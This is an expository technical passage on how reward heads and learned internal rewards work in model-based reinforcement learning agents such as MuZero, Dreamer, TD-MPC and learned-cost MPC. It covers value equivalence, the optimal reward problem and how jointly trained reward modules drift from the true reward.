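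MPAIL2 normally trains its encoder and transition model only to predict future latent states. In a simulated block-pushing task, Han and colleagues let the reward and value losses change the encoder as well. In four of five runs, the latent states of the demonstrations collapsed almost to a single point for part of the training. The reward module then couldn't distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own movements, so it gave no useful signal. The average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100. Both losses were changing the encoder at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which one caused the collapse.

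In the same task, Han and colleagues checked whether the learned reward ranked the robot's recent episodes in the same order as the true return. They compared the usual reward module, which receives two successive states, with one that receives a state and an action. Both rewards correlated with the true return early in training. Late in training, the rank correlation was 0.27 for the usual module and 0.00 for the other, where 1 would mean the same order. Han and colleagues explain that once the robot moves like the demonstrator, its actions no longer distinguish good episodes from bad ones, but the outcomes still do. The robot succeeded equally often with either module, so the success rate did not reveal that one reward had stopped tracking the true return.

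An experiment on a real robot arm compared the average reward in each episode with the block's final distance from the goal. After training, the correlation was strongly negative, as it should be, since a block closer to the goal should earn more reward. But untrained reward modules had correlations of similar size, positive or negative at random, because almost any function of the camera image depends on where the block ends up. Training contributed the correct sign, which every trained checkpoint had. However, these checkpoints came from only two training runs, and an untrained module would have the correct sign about half the time.

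## What does the reward head mean in MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC?

A robot that learns only from demonstrations has to construct its own reward. Most agents that plan with a learned model receive rewards during training, so designers can fit the reward module to those rewards. In three influential families of these agents, MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC, the reward module is a reward head, an output computed from a latent state that several other outputs share.

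A reward head is normally trained at every step to predict the reward the agent received, whereas the reward map in a value iteration network has no such target. The parts of these agents still learn jointly, but planning produces actions or training targets, and gradients from errors in the final action don't flow back through the plan into the reward head.

The head is therefore much less likely to learn a quantity other than reward in familiar situations. But the planner also applies it to predicted latent states and to actions the agent has rarely taken, where its output may not match the reward.

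### MuZero's joint loss

MuZero plays board games and Atari games without knowing their rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build it from three functions:

- The representation function turns past observations into a latent state, s⁰.
- The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and outputs the next latent state and a reward.
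- The prediction function takes a latent state, and outputs a value and a probability for each action.

To train them, MuZero encodes a moment from a recorded game and applies the dynamics function K = 5 times, using the actions that the agent took. It then compares the outputs at every step with what followed:

loss = Σₖ [lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted reward rᵏ with the observed reward u. The second compares the predicted value vᵏ with z, which in Atari is the discounted reward over the next ten steps plus a search's estimate of the discounted reward after that. The third compares the predicted action probabilities pᵏ with π, the probabilities that a search produced. The last term penalizes large network weights.

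Unlike TreeQN's main loss, MuZero's loss gives reward and value separate targets, so an error in one can't make up for an error in the other on the training data. Any layers that serve only the reward output receive gradients from the reward loss and the weight penalty. But the layers beneath them also serve the value and policy outputs, so all three losses shape the latent state.

MuZero trains its latent state only to predict rewards, values and policies. It has no loss that makes a predicted latent state resemble the encoding of the observation that actually followed, and none that makes it possible to reconstruct the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues leave the latent state free on purpose, so that the model doesn't use capacity on details that planning doesn't need. As a result, we can't simply decode the latent state into a picture to see what situation the reward head is evaluating.

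To choose an action, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree through repeated simulations. Each simulation moves down the tree from the current state, at each node taking the action with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q̄ is the average return found for that action, rescaled using the lowest and highest values in the tree. N(s) is the number of times the search has tried any action from this node, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried this one, and c is about 1.25. P is the policy prior, a learned guess at good actions that guides the search before any reward is computed. When a simulation reaches a new node, the search adds the predicted rewards along the path to the value at its end and updates the averages.

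Because of the rescaling, multiplying every predicted reward and value by ten doesn't change the search. The reward head's scale is still meaningful because the reward loss ties it to the observed rewards.

### Board games leave the reward head empty

In Go, chess and shogi, only the result counts, and Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it as a reward of −1, 0 or +1 on the last move. They omit the reward loss in these games, so the reward head doesn't learn to recognise wins. Instead, the value module learns to predict the final result from every position, and the search assumes that there are no rewards along the way.

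The value module's output also departs from the usual definition of value. No rewards remain after a game ends, so the value should then be 0. But MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, and training teaches the network to keep predicting the game's result there. A won game therefore has a value of 1. Similarly, the corridor's value module could output a positive number for the goal cell to make up for a reward module that output 0.

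The same MuZero architecture has a supervised reward head in Atari and an untrained one in Go. To make the Go agent pursue a different goal, a designer would have to change the value module and the policy prior.

A value module can contain detailed information about what earns reward even when the agent has no reward head. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent with neither a reward head nor a planner in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They edited game states and recorded how the predicted value changed. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of the tested cases, the predicted value was higher when the diamond and the pickaxe were both present than when either or both were missing.

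But these values are hard to read as rewards. Each achievement in Crafter earns its main reward only once, and the predicted value generally fell as Naderi and colleagues added tools and materials to the agent's inventory. They explain that a full inventory indicates few remaining rewards. An observer who read the value as a reward could conclude that the agent dislikes having tools.

### Dreamer's latent state has to predict observations

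Dreamer trains its latent state to do more than predict reward. In the third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023), a decoder reconstructs each observation from the latent state, and other outputs predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Two further losses make each latent state predictable from the previous one and the action.

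Hafner and colleagues tested which losses matter on 14 tasks by stopping either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients from changing Dreamer's latent state. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. This suggests that Dreamer's reward head uses a representation that would be useful even without the head's gradients, whereas MuZero's latent state is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies. However, the experiment measured performance, so it doesn't show that reconstruction makes the predicted rewards more accurate.

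Dreamer also uses the reward head differently, for training rather than for choosing actions. When Dreamer acts, a policy network called the actor chooses each action directly from the latent state, without planning. Dreamer trains the actor on imagined sequences of 16 steps. The world model predicts the latent states, the reward head assigns each a reward, and a value module called the critic estimates the return after the last step. Training makes actions more likely if they led to higher imagined returns than the critic predicted.

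Editing the reward head of a trained Dreamer agent doesn't by itself change the agent's behaviour. If training on imagined trajectories then continues, the actor and critic can learn the new goal, because their targets come from the head's predictions. In MuZero, the value targets contain observed rewards, so learning new values would require new experience or old experience with relabelled rewards.

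Dreamer's critic, too, depends only partly on the reward head. Hafner and colleagues also train it on recorded sequences with their real rewards, to help in environments where rewards are hard to predict. To change the goal, a designer would have to relabel those sequences or turn off the loss computed on them.

### Dreamer 4 freezes the model before practice

Dreamer 4 learns to play Minecraft from recordings and never touches the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, train it in three phases:

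1. A tokenizer learns to compress video frames, and a transformer learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions.
2. The transformer receives a task as an extra input, and new heads learn to predict the actions and rewards in the recordings. The video prediction loss stays on.
3. The policy practises on imagined sequences. Only the policy head and a new value head change, and the transformer stays frozen.

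The recordings contain 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, with no reward signal. Hafner and colleagues turned logged events, such as obtaining an item, into sparse yes-or-no rewards for 20 tasks. Murphy describes the reward functions as specific to Minecraft and learned from the dataset's metadata. The head therefore predicts researchers' labels for a given task, and the same imagined scene can have different rewards under different tasks.

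Two design choices help keep the task's goal from biasing the predictions. The part of the transformer that receives the task can attend to all the other parts, but they can't attend to it, so the task can affect the predicted future only through the actions. The video prediction loss uses ordinary stretches of play, without the extra clips of successful play that help train the other heads. Training video prediction on those clips could have made the imagined futures too optimistic. In the small grid that Wei and colleagues studied, where there was such pressure towards optimism, the learned transition model predicted illegal moves towards the goal.

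Freezing the transformer in the third phase prevents practice from altering the representation beneath the reward head. Hafner and colleagues found that training the whole transformer in this phase gives slightly better results but takes more compute. They add that the dynamics, policy prior and reward losses must then stay on "to preserve their functions". Designers of such systems rarely warn so directly that further training without those losses can change what the parts do.

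The finished agent obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 test episodes and a diamond in 0.7%. Among the agents Hafner and colleagues highlight in their main comparison, the best that only imitated the recordings obtained the pickaxe in 11%. Practising against the learned reward evidently improved the policy, so the reward head was good enough to learn from.

The reward head could still give the wrong reward for an imagined event. Many of the rewards depend on obtaining items, but when people played inside the world model, inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. If an iron pickaxe appears in the imagined inventory by mistake, the reward head may correctly recognise it and reward the agent for an item it didn't obtain.

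Training also penalizes the policy for moving too far from a frozen copy that imitates the recordings. Hafner and colleagues include this penalty to keep behaviour reasonable. It probably also keeps practice closer to situations where the reward head had training data, although they don't test this.

### TD-MPC matches the next encoding

TD-MPC, which Nicklas Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2022 for tasks such as controlling simulated robots, neither reconstructs observations nor leaves the latent state as free as MuZero does. It encodes an observation as z, predicts the next latent state from z and the action, and trains all the parts on a weighted sum of three losses:

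loss = c₁(r̂ − r)² + c₂(Q̂ − [r + γQ′])² + c₃‖ẑ′ − z′‖²

The first term fits the reward head to the observed reward. The second fits an action value to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The third, the latent consistency loss, pulls the predicted next latent state ẑ′ towards z′, the encoding of the next observation. Gradients don't flow into z′.

A consistency loss alone allows a useless solution where every observation gets the same encoding, which makes the next encoding trivial to predict. The reward and value losses discourage this because a constant latent state can't distinguish high rewards from low ones. But in MPAIL2, letting these losses change the encoder led to collapse in most runs, perhaps because its reward changes as the robot improves, while TD-MPC's reward has a fixed target.

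To act, TD-MPC samples sequences of actions, scores each by adding up its predicted rewards and a final value, and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. It takes the first action and plans again. TD-MPC2, from 2023, makes training more stable and extends this design to a single agent for 80 tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls it a "convergence point" in a chapter on world models.

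The reward head directly affects these plans, but often less than one might expect. TD-MPC2 normally looks three steps ahead. With a discount of 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a return of 100, of which the first three steps contribute only about 3. The value module supplies the other 97. Editing the reward head immediately changes the predicted reward for those three steps, but the value module's estimate still reflects the old task.

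| Agent | What shapes the latent state | Where the value targets come from | When the reward head is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Atari | Reward, value and policy losses | Observed rewards and search | In the search, during training and when acting |
| DreamerV3 | Mainly reconstruction | Mainly predicted rewards | In imagined practice |
| Dreamer 4 | Video reconstruction and prediction, then also actions and rewards | Predicted rewards | In imagined practice |
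| TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 | Latent consistency, reward and value losses | Observed rewards and later value estimates | In the search when acting |

### Correct values from an incorrect model

MuZero's designers justify its free latent state with value equivalence. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this using the Bellman update for a policy π:

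T_π v(s) = expected value of [r(s, a) + γv(s′)], with a chosen by π

Here v is any function that assigns a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of such functions if this update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

The sets of policies and functions determine how much the model can get wrong. Adding policies or functions can only rule models out, and if the sets include every policy and every function, only the true model remains. Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should instead choose sets that match the model's intended use. They prove that a model that fits the observed transitions as well as possible can fail to be value equivalent even when another model of the same size would be.

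Suppose the set of policies for the corridor contains only "always move right". The update then never uses the model's predictions for moving left. The model can predict that pushing against the wall in cell 1 earns 0.5 and still be value equivalent for this policy and any set of functions. But a planner that considers both actions will calculate that pushing left forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and never go to the goal.

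A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that the model give each policy in the set its correct value function. Many wrong models can meet this requirement even if the set contains every policy. In a grid with four rooms, one such model moved the agent diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow, but its errors balanced out and every policy had the correct value. A plan that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the real environment.

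This guarantee needs the model to be right about all deterministic policies, and MuZero's loss provides much less. Grimm and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the loss and under a smoothness assumption, that reducing the loss also reduces an upper limit on the model's error for one policy, the behaviour policy that collects the training data. If the best policy is not among those the model is right about, the model can assign it too low a value, and planning will then miss it.

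They also tested a remedy on 57 Atari games. They stored past policies with their value functions and trained the model to be right about those too. This slightly improved the median score, but it still covered only policies the agent had already followed.

Value equivalence alone barely constrains the reward head. In the corridor, a model could predict a reward of 0.9 for the first move right from cell 1 and end the episode there. The value of always moving right would be correct, but both the reward and the transition would be wrong. MuZero's reward loss excludes this model because the observed reward for that move is 0, but it can't exclude the false reward for pushing left if the agent never pushes left.

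### Errors grow away from familiar behaviour

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurate trained models are. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they added up the discounted rewards that the model predicted and compared the total with the true one. They call the difference a value prediction error, although the calculation doesn't use the value module.

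For the behaviour policy, the errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with the horizon, even within the number of steps the models were trained on (10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

He et al. then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. The error was larger for sequences that the behaviour policy was less likely to choose. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about later policies, which an improving agent needs to find.

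The next experiment tested whether search could find good actions using these models. Instead of using the value module, He et al. estimated the value of each new node by simulating random actions in the learned model. They compared a search guided by the policy prior with a "free" search, which gave every action the same prior probability.

Free search partly worked in Cart Pole, but much less well than with the true model, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When search used the policy prior and had enough simulations, it improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by less than with the true model. In Breakout, it didn't beat the prior.

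This test is severe. In Lunar Lander, the search could run up to 128 steps ahead, although the model was trained to predict only 10, and these models predict the results of random actions badly. An ordinary MuZero agent would stop searching much earlier and use its value module. The failure means that the learned rewards and transitions couldn't guide an unrestricted search by themselves. It doesn't mean that MuZero's planning is useless, and the complete agent did better than its policy prior in all three environments.

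He et al. conclude that the policy prior both saves time and keeps the search near actions for which the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, paths simulated with the prior had smaller errors than those simulated without it.

Learned models can still work when a search goes beyond its training conditions. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it matched an agent that searched with the true rules. In Atari, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations. Both searches used the policy prior and the value module, and the Go agent didn't predict rewards, so reward errors couldn't affect its search.

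### Is the reward head wrong, or the state it reads?

The measurements by He and colleagues don't show which part of the model causes the errors. After the first step, the reward head reads a latent state predicted by the dynamics function, so an error could come from either the head or the dynamics function. Suppose a corridor agent in cell 1 considers moving right twice. The true total is 0.9, and the model predicts 0. The head may have failed to learn that entering cell 3 is rewarded. Or the latent state may still represent cell 1 after the first predicted move, in which case the second move enters cell 2 and the head correctly outputs 0.

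The first step partly separates reward-head errors from transition errors, because its latent state comes from a real observation and not a predicted transition. Errors over short horizons were close to zero, so it's plausible that the reward heads were accurate on familiar states and that later errors came mostly from the predicted states. But a longer horizon also adds more rewards to the total, so the error could grow even if every step were equally accurate.

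Small errors aren't strong evidence for the reward head either. In the usual version of Cart Pole, the agent receives 1 for every step until the pole falls. A head that always outputs 1 would be nearly perfect over a few steps of competent play without representing anything about the pole. He et al. suggest that five steps may be too short in Breakout for different policies to earn visibly different rewards. They also add up the rewards before comparing them, so a prediction that is too high at one step can cancel one that is too low at the next.

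One could separate the causes better by encoding the real observation after each step and applying the reward head to that. If the head is right on the encoded state and wrong on the predicted one, the error more likely comes from the transition. This comparison is imperfect in MuZero because no loss requires encoded and predicted states to match. The head learns mostly from predicted states, so it might output the wrong reward for an encoded state that contains all the necessary information. The test suits TD-MPC better, since its consistency loss trains the two kinds of state to match.

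He and colleagues expect that reconstruction or consistency losses might generalise better when data are scarce, because they provide more information to learn from. When Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) added a reconstruction loss to MuZero in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the model became slightly more accurate, but the agent's behaviour didn't change qualitatively.

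### Much of the performance needs no search

Hamrick and colleagues mainly studied how much MuZero's search contributes at each stage. They tested eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and 9×9 Go. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy was at 0% and the full agent at 100%.

| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One-step lookahead for learning targets, no search for acting | 46.7% |
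| Full search for learning targets only | 68.5% |
| Full search for choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these, but no search at test time | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training. At test time it usually added little, although it was important in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. More search didn't reliably help. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than the normal agent's.

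The value module also limits the search. In another test, Hamrick et al. replaced the learned model with the real simulator, so that the rewards and transitions were correct, and used a breadth-first search, which tries all actions without regard to the policy prior. The value module was the only learned part left, and performance collapsed. They conclude that its errors are larger for actions that the policy rarely takes. He et al. removed the value module and found the same weakness in the rest of the model, which was unreliable away from familiar behaviour.

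When MuZero acts without search, the policy network reads the latent state directly, bypassing the reward head. The reward head helped shape the policy during training, because the searches that produced the policy's training targets used predicted rewards. But changing the head after training has no effect on an agent that acts without search.

Even with search, the policy prior can keep a changed reward from affecting which move is chosen. Suppose MuZero chooses between two moves, the prior gives right 99% and left 1%, and someone edits the reward head so that left earns a huge reward. If untried moves count as having value 0 and the first simulation goes right, then under the score formula the search won't try left until it has tried right more than 98 times, even if right has the lowest possible value. MuZero normally runs 50 simulations per move in Atari, so it never computes the new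 reward unless random exploration noise makes it try left.

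## When does a planner perform better with a reward that is not the true one?

A planner can sometimes earn more of the true reward by planning with a different one. Real planners look only a limited number of steps ahead, often with inaccurate models, and a changed reward can compensate for either weakness. If the agent is trained only on how well it performs, training will therefore move the reward module away from the true reward whenever that helps, even if the module started out correct.

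### The optimal reward problem

One reward function usually does two jobs: it measures how well an agent is doing, and it guides what the agent does. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. The true reward measures success by the designer's standards, while the agent acts on an internal reward that may be different. The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward r* that leads the agent to collect the most true reward:

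r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)], where h is the history that results when the agent uses r

F(h) is the total true reward in history h. Because the set of rewards searched includes the true one, the best reward in the set can't do worse. It does better only if the agent has a weakness that another reward can offset.

Suppose the planner in the three-cell corridor looks one step ahead and has no value module. In cell 1, both moves earn a true reward of 0, so the planner chooses at random. With the shaped rewards from earlier, whose potential is the optimal value function, moving left earns −0.09, so the planner moves right.

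| Lookahead from cell 1 | True reward: right, left | Shaped reward: right, left |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0, 0 | 0, −0.09 |
| Two steps | 0.9, 0 | 0, −0.09 |

With the true reward, the one-step agent eventually reaches the goal but wastes moves. Its expected return from cell 1 is about 0.82, compared with 0.9 when it plans with the shaped reward. A loss that measures only performance would therefore favour the shaped table, in which reaching the goal earns nothing. With two steps of lookahead, the planner's search reaches the goal from cell 1, and both rewards lead to the same behaviour.

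Singh and colleagues looked for such rewards by brute force, testing 54,000 reward functions. Their agent learned values by trial and error in a 6×6 grid with two boxes, and the true reward counted only the food it ate. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. The best reward function gave 0.7 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on whether the other box was open. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box, which would lead a reader to conclude that the designers wanted the boxes opened, although opening a box earned no true reward.

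### Shallow search and wrong models

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the benefit depends on the agent's limits. In their main task, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors and gets a true reward of 1 for each worm. The internal reward could also include a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current situation. This bonus encourages the bird to explore systematically when the worm is too far away for its planner to find.

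Tuning the internal reward separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9 made no difference at depth 0, where the agent acts randomly, or at depths 8 and 9, where the planner can always find the worm. It helped a great deal at the depths in between. Some planners with a tuned reward did at least as well as planners that used the true reward and looked two steps further ahead.

In the other tasks, the planner had practically unlimited depth but a wrong model. The table shows worms eaten per step. For the hidden-worm task, the last column comes from an agent that tracks where it has already looked. For the other two, it comes from the best route that avoids the problem area.

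| Task | True reward | Best internal reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Wind | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

When the bird couldn't see the worm from a distance, planning with the true reward earned far less than the 0.0060 earned by acting randomly. In the dark room, two neighbouring cells look identical to the agent. With the true reward, it keeps entering and leaving on the same side because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. The best internal reward penalises moves for which the model's recent predictions were wrong, so the agent walks around the room. The true task has no penalty for entering the room, but the internal reward's penalty compensates for a fault in the transition model, as the wall penalty does in a value iteration network.

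The reward tuned for the dark room also worked well in the wind task, where the agent earned 0.0782 with it. Sorg and colleagues call this result small and preliminary, but it suggests that such a reward can reflect a weakness of the agent more than any feature of one task.

### Training a reward through the planner

Trying thousands of reward functions is impractical for large agents. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replace the search with policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), which treats the reward's parameters as the parameters of a policy. Planning turns a reward into behaviour, so changing the reward changes the policy. PGRD works as follows:

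1. The planner computes action values to a fixed depth using the internal reward and its model.
2. A softmax turns these values into action probabilities, and the agent takes an action.
3. PGRD computes how each reward parameter would change the probability of that action. The gradient of an action value is the gradient of its immediate reward plus the discounted gradients of the rewards along the best continuation.
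4. It adds this to a fading record of the same calculation for earlier actions.
5. It changes the parameters in the direction of the record, by an amount proportional to the true reward just received.

Training makes actions that precede a true reward more likely. It uses the true reward to set the size of each update but never compares it with the internal reward.

In the worm task, Sorg and colleagues set the planner's initial internal reward to the true reward. Training the reward improved shallow planners but not those with six steps of lookahead, which was enough to reach the food in this version. When the reward had a separate number for each observation and action, planners of every depth approached the best possible performance.

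A reward can compensate for a wrong transition model. Sorg and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with a reward this flexible, a planner with unlimited depth can produce any table of action scores, whatever its model predicts. With a softmax over those scores, such a reward module can make the agent follow any policy.

One experiment used a model that left out the walls between the corridors. Agents of all planning depths eventually reached the best performance, but learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. The agent with depth 0, which ignores the model, learned fastest, because planning with this model was a handicap that the reward had to correct for. These rewards also started as random numbers near zero, so their only link to eating worms was the usefulness of the resulting behaviour.

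### Learned bonuses for tree search in Atari

Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, scaled this method up to 25 Atari games. Their planner uses the game emulator itself as its model, so its transitions are correct. For each decision, it simulates 100 sequences of up to 100 frames. Its internal reward is:

internal reward = change in game score + learned bonus

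The change in score counts as +1 or −1, whatever its size. A convolutional network computes the bonus for each action from the last four screens. Training changes only this network to maximize the true score, and lasts at most 5,000 games or a million steps.

The bonus significantly improved the score in 18 of the 25 games. Computing it takes time, so Guo and colleagues also tested the planner without a bonus but with a similar amount of extra computation, which it used either to search twice as deep or to simulate twice as many sequences. The last column below shows the better of these two results. The planner with the bonus scored higher than both in 15 of the 18 games.

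| Game | No bonus | Learned bonus | No bonus, larger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 |
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,928 | 10,312 | 6,259 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 |
| UpNDown | 127,515 | 103,351 | 144,410 |

Even if the best internal reward can't do worse than the true one, training may not find the best one, as the lower score in UpNDown illustrates.

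Guo and colleagues also examined the learned bonus. In Q*Bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by falling off. The score doesn't change during the fall, and the life is lost many steps later. The learned bonus is negative for the hop that leads off the edge and positive for the other hops. In Ms. Pacman, it is negative for continuing towards an enemy. The bonus reflects later consequences, so it is closer to a value than to an immediate reward.

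Because the design adds the bonus to a fixed true reward, an observer can still read each separately. If one network produced the sum, as in many jointly trained planners, an observer who saw a penalty for hopping left couldn't tell whether it was part of the game's scoring. Even with separate parts, the reward is difficult to edit. Someone who replaced the game score with a new goal would also have to retrain the bonus, because it would otherwise keep encouraging whatever helped with the old goal.

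*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* extends the idea beyond planners by examining whether agents that learn a policy directly can also learn useful internal rewards.

### Learned costs in robots and cars

Robotics engineers have long planned with objectives other than the true one. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly plans a short sequence of control inputs that minimises a cost, applies the first one and plans again. A drone racing team cares about lap times and crashes, but these objectives are sparse and not differentiable, so a conventional controller minimises the drone's distance from a precomputed path instead. Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, note that this cost is usually unrelated to the high-level task. Its terms are still clearly labelled, with one set of weights penalising deviations from the path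 and another penalising deviations from the planned control inputs.

Romero and colleagues let a neural network choose the cost. At each moment, the network reads the observation and outputs the coefficients of a quadratic function of the drone's state x and control input u. For each step of the plan, the cost is:

cost = zᵀQz + pᵀz, where z contains x and u

The controller minimises the total, and reinforcement learning on the task's reward trains the network through the controller. In simulation and on a real drone, the system matched the superhuman performance of the best reinforcement learning without a planner, at speeds of up to 21 metres per second. *CA-AC-MPC* (Buo, Cammarota and colleagues, 2026) made the method 10 to 100 times faster in simulation. Its lap times were similar to, and sometimes better than, those of a network without a planner.

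A large entry in the learned Q need not mean, as it would in a conventional cost, that the designers care about that part of the state. Romero and colleagues report a relationship between the learned costs and the curvature of the critic's value function, as one would expect if the costs had absorbed some of the long-term value. In Buo and colleagues' formulation, the planner has no separate term for what happens after its last step, so the costs within the short plan also have to account for the rest of the lap. The one-step planner in the corridor also lacked a separate term for what happened after its step.

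This kind of cost is flexible enough to let the network bypass planning. If the network sets all the weights on the state to zero and outputs the cost u² − 6u, the minimum is at u = 3 whatever the transition model predicts. Since the network chooses new coefficients for every observation, it could set every action this way. Romero and colleagues' drones probably don't rely entirely on this. Their success rates stayed high when their mass, inertia or turning limits changed, and held up better than those of a network without a planner. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the planner's model of the dynamics.

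Romero and colleagues cite a self-driving system that combines a forecaster of other vehicles' movements, a planner and a controller in one differentiable pipeline. Driving costs often keep familiar labels, such as delay or closeness to other cars, but the labels don't determine what the trained weights represent. Suppose a human driver at a junction assigns a cost of 1 to waiting and 50 to making another car brake. If pulling out has a 3% chance of making another car brake, its expected cost is 1.5, so the driver waits.

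Now suppose the forecaster predicts only a third of the real chance. With the correct weight of 50, the planner computes a cost of 0.5 and pulls out. Training it to imitate the driver raises the weight to about 150, and its decisions then match the driver's at every gap. But if engineers later install an accurate forecaster and keep that weight, the car's decisions will get worse, because it will wait at a gap with a 1% chance, where the driver would go.

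### The case for decision-aware training

These methods belong to a wider approach, decision-aware training, which trains the parts of an agent for their effect on its decisions. Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on it and found a shared principle that designers should train both the model and the policy to increase the return in the real environment. Most of this work concerns transition models, and the reviewers assume that the reward is known, but the argument is similar for a reward module. As with value equivalence, the aim is to use limited capacity for what affects decisions. Wei and colleagues call differentiable planning the most direct version because all the parts are trained on the same objective and fewer separate losses have to be designed.

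The reported advantages over ordinary prediction training are clearest when the model is weak. Optimal Model Design beat ordinary training in Cart Pole and a simulated robot task when the network was small or the observations contained irrelevant information. Another method, which gives more weight to prediction errors that affect value, performed about as well as ordinary training with a large network and better with a small one. A third method did better than ordinary training with irrelevant information in a simple control problem, but not on simulated robots.

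Some errors training introduces are useful. In one method the survey covers, the learned model tends to predict that goals are closer than they are, which makes them easier for the agent to find when rewards are rare.

According to the same survey, a decision-aware agent's model is no longer trained to match the truth, so correcting it in some states and not in others may upset the balance that made the agent's decisions good, as replacing the forecaster did in the driving example.

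Wei and colleagues also warn that a misspecified reward or training environment is "likely harder" to identify and debug in these agents. This is a brief remark, not an experimental finding, but it is plausible. Suppose a designer accidentally gives the corridor agent a reward of 0.2 for every push against the wall, so that it never goes to the goal. If the reward module was trained separately on the received rewards, the 0.2 appears in its output. In a jointly trained agent, the same behaviour could come from too high a value for cell 1 or from a wrong prediction about where the push leads, so the designer could inspect the reward module and find nothing wrong.

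### Do deeper search and better models remove the incentive?

As planners improve, end-to-end training may gain less from learning a reward that differs from the true one. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a different reward. Their results with exact search support this, since the benefit disappeared once the planner could look far enough ahead.

A good value module can have the same effect as a deeper search. Sorg, Singh and Lewis prove in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that adding a value estimate at the end of every plan is equivalent to potential-based shaping with that estimate as the potential. In cell 1 of the corridor, a one-step planner with the true reward and correct values scores moving right at 0.9 and left at 0.81. With the shaped reward and no value module, the scores are 0 and −0.09.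 The gap is 0.09 in both cases. So if the search is exact and the values are correct, changing the reward cannot improve the planner further.

Most large planners sample possible futures instead of examining them all. Sampling adds noise at every level of the tree, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. A correction at the end of the plan can't fully repair these errors. Sorg and colleagues tested this in random 5×5 mazes with eight pits. With correct values at the end of each plan, a sampling planner did better at depth 1 than at depth 3. With freely trained rewards, planners came close to the best possible behaviour at every depth tested. In a version without random movement, a tree search that simulated 100 sequences also came close with freely trained rewards, even when its plans were 15 steps long.

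In the Atari experiments, a larger search beat the learned bonus in only 3 of the 18 games where the bonus helped, including Asterix. But Guo and colleagues only doubled the search, so a much larger one might have beaten the bonus in more games.

A better model doesn't necessarily help either, because planners exploit its remaining errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that the old problem of objective mismatch has returned in research on recent video-generating world models, because researchers often judge these models by how realistic their videos look. Such a model can improve on its usual measures without reducing the errors that a reward module has to compensate for.

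Training can favor an incorrect reward even when the planner is perfect. In the first corridor example, the planner's model and search were exact, but imitation training still changed correct rewards.

Removing the incentive to drift also doesn't return a drifted module to the true reward. Once the corridor planner looks two steps ahead, the true and shaped rewards lead to the same choices, so a loss on those choices doesn't favor the true reward.

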